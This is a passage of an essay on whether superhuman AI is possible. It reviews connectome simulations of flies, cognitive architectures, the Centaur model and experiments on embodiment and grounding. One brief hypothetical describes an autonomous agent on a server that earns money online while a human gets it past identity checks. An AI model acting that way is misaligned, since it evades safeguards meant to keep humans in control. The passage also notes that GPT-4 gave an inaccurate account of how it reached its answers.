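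Shiu and colleagues took all these values from earlier research except the 0.275 millivolts, which was the model's only adjustable number. They didn't train the model. When they switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the simulated brain to MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. Activity reached MN9 in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the strengths at random.

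The researchers then tested the model on living flies, bred so that light would activate a chosen type of neuron. Of 106 types, the model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and was wrong about 4, so it was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. That score is a little less impressive than it looks, because only 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis, and always answering "no" would have been right 87% of the time. But guessing would not have identified 10 of those 14 with only one false positive.

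The model also predicted something new. Researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. This matched the behavior of real flies, which were less likely to reach for weak sugar water when the neurons were activated but still reached for strong sugar water. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% excluding the screen of 106 types.

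Some of the model's failures are informative because they show what it leaves out. The model predicted no role in feeding for a type of neuron called Usnea, but flies feed less when it is silenced. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include. When they disabled a gene that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, flies also fed less. The model also did badly with inhibitory neurons. Its neurons are all silent until something stimulates them, so there is often no activity to inhibit.

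A second group modelled the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained 50 versions of the model to detect motion. According to The Transmitter, the activity in these models agreed almost entirely with 26 studies of living flies. But the neurobiologists Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin found that cells with partly similar connections did not necessarily respond to similar sights. Clandinin thinks such models are useful for understanding roughly what a region does but are unreliable about single cells.

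This gives premise 3 some support, because a very simple model recovered real functions from a map. But the functions are simple. Feeding and grooming are both short paths from a sensation to a movement, and the model has no hunger, memory or learning.

### The "uploaded" fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating, next to a display of its brain activity, and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

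Eon Systems explained its method on 10 March in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had connected Shiu's brain model, the visual model and NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of a fly's body. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in the brain model. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few of these neurons in the model. Some stand for turning, one for walking forward and others for grooming or feeding. The program passes the commands to separate controllers, which move the legs.

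Eon compares the command neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict a lot about where the car will go without modelling the engine. The simulated brain likewise steered controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The lifelike movement of the legs was therefore not evidence about the brain model, and it is wrong to call the result an upload. Eon acknowledged that its engineers had chosen the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, that the visual activity displayed was mostly "decorative", and that the work did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole behaviour. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was not a full copy and said he might prefer the term "embodied model".

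About two weeks after Eon's announcement, the neuroscientist Bing Brunton and her team posted a deliberately absurd counterexample, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), in which they put a worm's brain in a fly's body. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The worm's motor neurons fed into an artificial neural network that controlled 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The team trained this network by trial and error to copy the movements of real flies, and left the worm's brain unchanged.

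The sphinx walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons, so the worm's connectome can't have encoded how flies walk. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the trained network did all the learning, and that the worm's brain only supplied signals rich enough for the network to use.

Lifelike behaviour supports a brain model only if a wrong model would be less likely to produce it. If a fly's body walks well with a fly's brain, a worm's brain or, as in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, an artificial network and no connectome, we learn almost nothing from its walking about which brain is correct. The same is true of any model with a flexible trained part between the brain and the behaviour.

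The experiment also has gaps. The journal eLife published it with reviews on 17 August 2026, and its editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's brain, but one reviewer pointed out that they had not tested one. Two others noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's connectome may have contributed a real rhythm that was useful for walking. If so, the worm's connectome might not work for a task such as navigating by sight. Because Eon had not released all the details of its fly, the sphinx could not be an exact test of Eon's method.

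One of the reviewers also asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way on purpose. One way is to scramble the connectome and see whether the fly still walks. If it does, the wiring was not responsible. Shiu and colleagues ran a scrambling test in 2024, and the sugar response almost disappeared. Their original model also had no trained part that could make up for a wrong brain. The sphinx is therefore a good objection to the claim that Eon uploaded a fly, but not to the evidence about taste and feeding.

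In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by the research campus HHMI Janelia, Google and others. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Eon's fly had lacked. This should make it easier to connect a simulated brain to a body. Within days, people had posted videos of the virtual fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and the shooter Doom. Mineault looked into the ones whose code he could find. The creator of the Beat Saber video said that the fly had trained on a single song and couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a flexible trained program produced the behavior and the connectome didn't matter. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact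 connectome to handle the whole path from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

### A chip and a single neuron

Even complete data might not be enough to understand a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers already understood completely. They treated the processor as a brain and three video games as its behaviours. One of their methods was to disable each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. Those transistors perform some basic operation that Donkey Kong happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors. The methods found patterns in the data but did not reveal how the processor was organised.

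This weakens the hope that larger datasets will explain the brain by themselves. The experiment is more encouraging for emulation, because its chip was itself a simulation that enthusiasts had reconstructed from photographs of a real one. The simulation ran the games correctly because engineers know exactly what a transistor does. Chalmers's claim that people could copy a brain without a theory of how it thinks holds for the chip, but copying still requires a good theory of the parts.

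Neurons are much more complicated than transistors. A neuron receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites, which can process signals before they reach the cell body. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that it takes a two-layer artificial network to predict the average firing rate of a pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, from its inputs. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to predict the timing of each spike, to the millisecond, in a very detailed computer model of a rat's neuron, and needed five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor from the modelled neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so that receptor accounted for much of the complexity.

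Another review, *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, describes a human neuron whose main dendrite responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. Computer scientists call this operation "exclusive or", and a single unit of a standard artificial network can't perform it.

So we shouldn't expect 86 billion simple units to match the abilities of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But the results also show that fairly small networks can imitate a complicated neuron. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* reports an artificial network that learned to reproduce the behaviour of detailed model neurons. It simulated 50 of them more than a thousand times faster than conventional software, and was predicted to simulate 5,000 of them 100,000 times faster. An emulation might therefore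 reproduce much of what a neuron does without calculating every current in every branch, provided someone has measured the neuron well enough to train the network.

### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024. Of the respondents, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were only 12% and 7% respectively, so the sample may not be typical. However, the invitation did not mention emulation, which makes it less likely that enthusiasts for the idea were overrepresented.

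Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. Only about 46% thought it possible in principle to read a memory from a perfect static picture of a brain, down to its individual molecules, and 32% did not.

The survey then described an animal's brain that technicians had preserved perfectly with chemicals and cold. Respondents estimated the probability that someone could in theory use it to create an emulation that behaved as if it had the animal's memories. The median answer was 40% if the only recordings of brain activity came from other members of the species, and 62% if there were also recordings from the animal itself. On an easier question, whether such a brain would contain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%, but few respondents seem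 to have held that view, since the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

Respondents also gave the year by which they thought an emulation of each of three species was 50% likely. The median answers were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, they put the chance at 10% by 2075 and 90% by 2200, which roughly fits Chalmers's "within centuries". But the typical respondent also expected to wait another two decades for an emulation of the worm, which has only 300 neurons and whose wiring diagram was mapped decades ago.

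### Missing data or a barrier in principle

Failed attempts to emulate the worm would be evidence that emulation is impossible if researchers had measured everything that seemed relevant and included it all in the model. They are far from having done this. Nobody has recorded 90% of the neurons of any animal at once, few connectomes include much chemistry, and models of the worm leave out neuropeptides. When a model without neuropeptides fails to predict what a neuropeptide neuron does, as happened with Usnea, the natural conclusion is that the model needs neuropeptides.

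Studying the worm could also help settle the dispute between Chalmers and Chirimuuta about how much detail a copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and chemistry from the same small animals, then finding out which details a model can do without. If simple neurons and a few chemical signals are enough, Chalmers's assumption that a useful copy can be approximate will be much more plausible. If the model works only when it includes nearly every molecule, Chirimuuta will have good evidence that making a digital copy of a human brain is impractical.

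Even then, engineers would lose only the option of emulating a brain, because they don't need a map of anyone's brain to train a program to play chess or prove theorems.

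## What models of the mind show

Since the 1950s, psychologists have been writing programs that solve problems the way people do, also without a map of anyone's brain. If one of these programs captured how people think, it would be direct evidence for premise 2, because it would run on a chip. Engineers might then improve it until it surpassed people. The older programs are theories that someone wrote down rule by rule. The newer ones are neural networks, which researchers train and then compare with people.

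### Soar, ACT-R and the Common Model

In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, complained that psychologists were producing isolated findings, each with its own small theory. He wanted a single set of mechanisms to account for all of them. In the early 1980s he, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began building the cognitive architecture Soar, which he later proposed as a candidate for that set. The other main candidate is Anderson's ACT-R. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who had helped develop ACT-R, outlined what the leading architectures had come to share. Researchers now call this outline the Common Model of Cognition.

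The Common Model has a small working memory for the current situation, a long-term memory for facts and experiences, another for skills, and components for perception and movement. Skills are stored as rules that specify what to do in a given kind of situation. The system runs in cycles, each lasting about 50 milliseconds in a person. In each cycle, it finds the rules that match working memory, selects one action and updates working memory with the result.

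Suppose an ACT-R model is adding 37 and 25, starting with the right-hand column. Its working memory holds the digits 7 and 5 and the goal of adding them. Two rules match, one for recalling the answer and one for counting up from 7. The model picks the rule that has worked better in the past, with some random variation. Here it picks recall and retrieves the sum from long-term memory. Once "7 + 5 = 12" is in working memory, another rule matches, which writes down 2 and carries 1, and the next cycle starts.

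The time this recall takes depends on past use. If the model used the fact t₁, t₂, … seconds ago, the fact's activation is

A = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …),

and recall takes F·e^(−A) seconds, where F is a constant that researchers fit to human data. (The full theory adds random noise and the influence of context.) A fact used only once, 100 seconds ago, takes 10F to recall, and one used 400 seconds ago takes 20F. A fact used at both times takes 6.7F. If activation drops too low, recall fails. One equation therefore covers forgetting, practice and speed.

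When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it treats the impasse as a new problem, solves it separately and stores the solution as a new rule, so it can act immediately next time.

These architectures have explained a fair amount. ACT-R models reproduce how long people take to recall facts, the errors they make in simple arithmetic and how much worse they steer while dialling a phone. The theory also led to algebra tutoring software that many American schools have used. In 1997 Soar programs flew simulated military aircraft in a large training exercise.

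None of them became superhuman across many domains, partly because that wasn't the aim. A model that never forgot anything would be a bad theory of human memory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, regard such limits as a strength. They point out that no serious theory of the mind would let people remember long lists better than short ones, so these theories rule something out. (Lebiere is one of the authors.)

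Removing the human limits wouldn't have been enough, though. An ACT-R model with perfect memory would add numbers faster, but it still couldn't read a contract unless someone gave it the rules and facts for doing so. Oh and Gobet (2026) note in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* that each new kind of experiment typically needs new components. Soar's learning from impasses doesn't solve this problem, because it mostly speeds up reasoning the system could already do. People are far more flexible. In an example from van Rooij and colleagues, someone can play chess, work out why an angry opponent has left the room, and later use the episode in a novel.

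So the architectures give premise 2 some support for particular abilities, such as recall and arithmetic, but they offer little evidence that people can build a machine with the whole range of human abilities, let alone a better one.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur has the breadth that the architectures lack, but no one specified how it reaches its choices. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain English transcripts, one for each participant, to create Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They left Llama's own numbers unchanged, added 0.15% as many new ones, and trained these for five days on a single chip to predict what each participant would choose next. *Nature* published the work in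 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and a collection of specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57%). The gain looks small partly because human choices are partly random, which limits how well any model can predict them. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

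Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. In the "two-step task", a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet, and then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. Centaur was trained on this game but not on a version with magic carpets, and it predicted players' choices in the new version better than Llama or a specialised model did. It also did better on a game with three slot machines after training on games with two, though some of its training games had more than three. In logical reasoning, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data, training raised the typical probability that the model assigned to a person's answer from 15% to 19%.

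Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on new experiments from Psych-201, a dataset with 208,021 participants. They report an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Smaller models trained in the same way generalise less well. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen of them and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had no psychological training.

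### Whether Centaur reads the question

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu raise the possibility that Centaur predicts choices well without using much of the information that people use. For example, a participant who has pressed the same key ten times will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks in which it had done best. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction always to answer "J". Centaur did not follow that instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the previous choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two tasks. But it did best with the original text, so it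 was using some of the deleted text.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test, with 27 experiments and eight of their smaller models instead of Centaur itself. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each deletion:

R = (ln k − L′)/(ln k − L).

Here k is the number of options, L is the model's score with the full text and L′ is its score after the deletion. Guessing scores ln k, so R is 1 if the deletion doesn't change the score and 0 if the model then does only as well as guessing. Without instructions, R was 0.84. Replacing what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "some points" as well lowered R to −0.12. When little more than the list of past choices remained, R was −0.26. A negative value means that the models did worse than guessing because they gave high probabilities to choices participants didn't make.

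Some of this fall may have occurred because the edited text was unlike anything in training. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models only continue a pattern of key presses. The two results are compatible if the models mostly ignore the instructions because the rest of the transcript makes the task clear.

### Predicting people and behaving like them

Suppose someone plays the left of two slot machines 50 times and then the right one 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the last 99 turns, but if it played by itself, it would never switch machines. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, 2025) therefore let Centaur make its own choices instead of predicting someone else's.

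In a game where the better machine changes halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Ordinary Llama adapted more, although it was worse at prediction. The comparison in this game was with a standard learning model, not with real players. In a second game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored like humans in the same game. In a third test, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur had no training on this test and made many more errors than people do, often because it kept using the old rule.

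In other ways, Centaur performs too well to match people. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, told *Science* that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and that he could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond (quoted in ArnoldIT, 2025). In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues argue that nothing in the model imposes human limits on it.

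Remembering 256 digits is a serious defect in a model meant to explain human memory, but an advantage in a machine that has to get work done. The card-sorting result is different because Centaur was worse than people at the task.

### Prediction and explanation

Bowers and colleagues think that even if Centaur predicted everything people do, nobody would know why they do it, just as sailors used tables to predict the tides long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity causes them. Orr and colleagues go further and say that Centaur can't lead to a unified theory of the mind, because it includes no proposed mental mechanisms. They suspect that it could learn equally well from data in which memories improved with age.

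A model that explains nothing can still help people find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz's team used another language model to generate an explanation, which was that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, against 72.5 for Centaur. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, in which people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability was easy to understand and scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

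In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) also deny that Centaur is general. They imagine a demon that can compare any two tasks perfectly, including the procedure used to perform them. In every experiment, Centaur reads the start of a story about a participant and predicts how it continues. The demon would therefore find no difference between any two of the 160 experiments, and would conclude that Centaur performs the same task in all of them.

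I don't find this convincing. Described that coarsely, a person also performs only one task, turning sensory signals into muscle movements. Orr and colleagues would presumably answer that people follow different procedures for different tasks. But a large network may do so too, and describing its inputs and outputs can't settle whether it does. How one counts tasks also matters less for superhuman AI, because a program that could finish a story about a doctor by writing the correct diagnosis would be useful to patients regardless.

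### Scoring networks against brains

Researchers can compare a network's internal activity with a brain's, as well as comparing inputs and outputs. Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They gave Centaur the same games as text and recorded its internal activity before each choice and after each outcome. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining steps. For each person and brain region, a computer finds the weighted sum of the network's activity that best matches the scans, typically using two-thirds of the data. It then predicts the rest. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the scans, where 1 is perfect.

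Centaur scored higher than Llama on this measure, although it was not trained on brain data. In a second study, in which people read short sentences, the correlation rose by an average of only 0.007. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues had already found that language models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

Bowers and colleagues had criticised this method in a 2022 paper on networks that recognise objects in photographs. Their main point was that features go together in ordinary pictures. An elephant has an elephant's shape and skin, so a network that relies on skin texture can predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. Researchers have to separate the two to find out which one matters. Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this with pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin, which people mostly saw as a cat but standard networks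 mostly classified as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the networks with the best brain scores explained almost none of what psychologists had learned from experiments of this kind.

Olivia Guest, one of the authors of the Ingenia Theorem, and Andrea Martin made a more general objection in 2023. The reasoning they criticise runs as follows:

1. If a network works like a brain, its activity will correlate with the brain's.
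2. Its activity does correlate with the brain's.
3. So the network works like a brain.

This inference is invalid, because something else could produce the correlation. Guest and Martin give the example of a digital clock and an analogue one. At 3:40, the digital clock shows a 3 and a 40, and the analogue clock's hour hand stands at 30 × 3 + 40/2 = 110 degrees from the top. The same weighted sum gives the hand's position at any other time, so the digits would get a perfect score on the test that Binz and colleagues used, even though the analogue clock has gears and the digital one has electronic counters.

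As with the digital sphinx, a good match is evidence for a model only if a network with a different mechanism would probably score worse. Da Pelo and colleagues tested this in the two-step task by giving other language models a description of the game to consult, without training them on people's choices. These models predicted choices about as well as Centaur, and their output also matched the brain scans closely. The comparison is approximate because Da Pelo and colleagues estimated probabilities from repeated answers and did not use the models' internal activity. If it holds up, a high score on this task is weak evidence about mechanism.

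Stronger evidence comes from changing something inside a network and watching the effect. McGrath and Russin cite research in which linguists' diagrams of sentence structure could be reconstructed from the internal states of language models. Those states also seem to help cause the models' grammatical behaviour. If they do, the networks have arrived at something linguists had already proposed for people, which is harder to explain as a coincidence of correlated features.

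### If networks and brains converge, and if they don't

If further experiments of this kind show networks and brains solving many problems by the same steps, that would be good evidence for substrate independence. Philosophers would no longer have to rely on imaginary robots, because the same procedure would be running in neurons and in silicon. Cognitive science would then provide much of the support that the argument for superhuman AI needs for premise 2. It would give less support to premise 4, since a shared procedure, like an emulated brain, would only match people unless someone ran it faster or improved it.

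If machines turn out to use different mechanisms from people, machines that perform well are evidence that human mechanisms aren't necessary for that performance. This would make it harder to learn about people from networks, but it wouldn't be a problem for engineers. The case for superhuman AI would then rest less on cognitive science than its proponents say, and more on the machines' own results.

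The evidence so far is mixed, as a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues shows. Language models start as "base" models, which learn to predict text. Companies then train them further to follow instructions and reason correctly. Across three families of models, this further training made them worse at predicting what people do. In Alibaba's Qwen family, newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but the gap between base models and the assistants made from them grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, and they concern people's behaviour rather than the mechanisms behind it.

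The gap was largest in language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, and where most people get a question wrong, a model cannot both answer correctly and answer as most people do. Companies that want the best performance therefore have a reason to train models away from human behaviour wherever people tend to make mistakes.

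## Experiments on whether intelligence needs a body

Centaur learned about slot machines and treasure only from transcripts. Some philosophers and roboticists think that no machine without a body can match people, because human intelligence depends on embodiment, which means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Their objection combines three claims: that a mind needs a body to learn, that concepts get their content from the senses and from movement, and that nothing without a body can act intelligently. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For example, a mind might need a body to learn but not to use what it has learned, since a physicist who becomes paralysed can go on doing physics.

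The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1970s onwards that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. An experienced driver can feel that the car is going too fast for a bend, but couldn't write down how they know. Dreyfus concluded that this know-how comes from living in the world with a body, and that no set of symbols could capture it. His argument is a bigger problem for programs like Soar, whose rules someone had to write, than for neural networks, which also learn skills that nobody can write down.

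The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the strongest claim about action in a 1991 article, *Intelligence without representation*. According to Ma and Narayanan's summary in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), Brooks claimed that intelligence requires only perception and action, and that internal models of the world just make it more tractable.

The claim about concepts comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who built on Searle's Chinese room. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. In 1990 Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the link between symbols and things outside them that gives the symbols meaning.

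### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment on whether learning requires a body. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day in a small carousel with striped walls. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. The other sat in a basket on the opposite arm of the carousel, which moved the basket whenever the first kitten stepped or turned, and in the same way. Both kittens therefore saw nearly the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

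The active kittens learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and they avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The passive kittens did neither reliably, although they could see. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, they could do both.

This is good evidence that kittens need to move themselves to learn to guide movement by sight. It is much weaker evidence about minds without bodies, because both groups had bodies and both tests measured bodily skills. The groups differed in whether they controlled their own movement. A program that learns only from recorded text is in some ways like the passive kitten, while one that runs code, sees the error message and tries again is more like the active kitten, even though it has no body. Roboticists have also repeated the comparison with a mobile robot, whose simple visual system developed differently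 when the robot controlled its own movement. So the benefit of control doesn't seem to be limited to living animals.

### What blind people know about appearance

Harnad's problem suggests that people who have never seen should know little about how things look. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this with 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in print or Braille, into piles by similarity in shape, skin texture or colour. The two groups' piles correlated strongly for shape (0.81) and texture (0.77) but much less for colour (0.35).

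If the blind participants had relied on descriptions they had heard, they should have done best on colour, since the sighted participants found it by far the easiest of the three to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. The participants' answers fit this explanation. Nearly all the blind participants knew that pigeons have feathers, but half said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted participants chose the parrot, whereas most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and just over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while most sighted participants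 said skin.

Knowing the kind of animal helps little with colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, argued in reply that the way sighted people talk doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours. If they are right, the weak result for colour reflects what people mention, and a machine could learn the colours from photographs instead.

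Blind people can still touch, hear and move, so these results show only that knowledge of appearance doesn't require sight. A text-only language model is a more extreme test because it has no senses. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups and GPT-4 gave higher numbers for objects that benefit from being colourful, such as a book of fairy tales, than for similar objects that don't, such as an instruction manual. Sighted participants' answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate group of sighted people, compared with 0.59 for blind participants' answers. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of both the blind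 and the sighted participants.

GPT-4 explained one answer by mentioning the manuals it had "seen". It had seen none, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its estimates. But the estimates show that text contains a lot of information about appearance and that a machine can extract it.

### Rating words without senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four language models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales, and compared the ratings with those thousands of people had given earlier. Seven scales were fairly abstract, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six were sensory, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The other five were about movement, such as how much people experience the flower with their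 hands and arms.

For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of this in 16 of the 28 comparisons on the abstract scales, 4 of the 24 on the senses, and 2 of the 20 on movement. A supporter of embodiment would predict this pattern.

All six successes on the sensory and movement scales came from GPT-4, which was trained on pictures as well as text. It improved on its text-only predecessor mostly on the scales most closely related to vision, though the two models probably differed in other ways too. On touch, and on the use of hands and arms, GPT-4's ratings matched individual people's ratings better than those ratings matched one another. So a model without hands evidently can learn which things people handle. The match can be this close because individual ratings vary a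 lot, and a model that gives roughly average answers can match each person more closely than another person does.

When asked how much it experienced a word through its senses, the model kept answering that it had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much "human beings" do. The experiment therefore tested models' knowledge of human experience. A model could score low on movement and still excel at tasks that require no movement, and a high score wouldn't mean that it could catch a ball.

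*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with people. Each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers classified the answers as sensations and movements, feelings, social situations or word associations, then checked whether the models drew on the same categories as people for the same words. Two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97 on this measure. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, and larger models did no better. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

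Yet when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour, touch and so on, the best one reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and here larger models did do better. So the models have much of the information but don't use it spontaneously, as people do. This difference in how they think could make a model worse at writing a moving eulogy, though its user could ask it to think about feelings first, and it matters less for proving a theorem about groups.

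### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that it needs a body. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and they count a system as intelligent if it has four properties:

1. **Motivation.** An agent has to rank some states of its environment above others. The symbols alone don't supply a ranking, so it must come from something outside them. It need not come from a body, since people can train a program by telling it which of its answers are better.
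2. **Prediction.** This needs neither grounding nor a body, as language models show.
3. **An understanding of causes.** An agent learns what causes what by acting and observing the result. It needs an environment with consistent rules, but the environment can be digital.
4. **Learning from experience.** An agent needs feedback on how well it is doing and a method of improving. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level in this way, without a body.

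They conclude that intelligence doesn't require a body, since a digital agent can have all four properties, but that it does require grounding, since three of the four do.

The conclusion about bodies follows if the four properties are sufficient for intelligence. The conclusion about grounding also requires that nothing could be intelligent without them. Ma and Narayanan argue for sufficiency by trying to show that a system with the four properties would satisfy each of five published definitions of intelligence. They add that prediction alone would satisfy none of the definitions, but this doesn't rule out some other route to intelligence that needs no grounding.

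Their notion of grounding is also broad. A chess program qualifies because its moves have consistent consequences under the rules of chess, and a program that writes proofs would qualify if another program checked them. Neither example explains how the word "cat" gets connected to cats, which is what Harnad wanted to know.

The definition of intelligence matters most for physical skill. One objection is that only an embodied agent can develop physical intuition, such as a feel for how a full cup will behave when tilted. Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence doesn't require this intuition, because intelligence is mastery of one's environment and an agent in a digital environment doesn't handle physical objects. But one of their five definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures intelligence by success in a wide range of environments, which surely includes kitchens and building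 sites. If physical skill were a fifth property on the list, the argument would be harder to defend, because they concede that learning from a body may be the only tractable way to acquire it.

Their own example shows the same limit. They imagine an agent on a server that has to earn money online, for instance by selling software. A cooperative human follows its instructions and gets it past identity checks. The agent does all the thinking, but it relies on the human whenever the task requires a body.

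None of this is a serious problem for superhuman AI, because a machine could surpass everyone at mathematics and programming whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

### Goals and staying alive

The best argument that intelligence needs a body concerns where goals come from. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that reasoning grew out of homeostasis, which keeps temperature, blood sugar and so on within the limits an animal can survive. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela went further and described living itself as a process of cognition. On this view, food, warmth and danger matter to an animal because it will die if it gets them wrong. Nothing matters in this way to a chess program, which pursues checkmate only because someone made that the goal.

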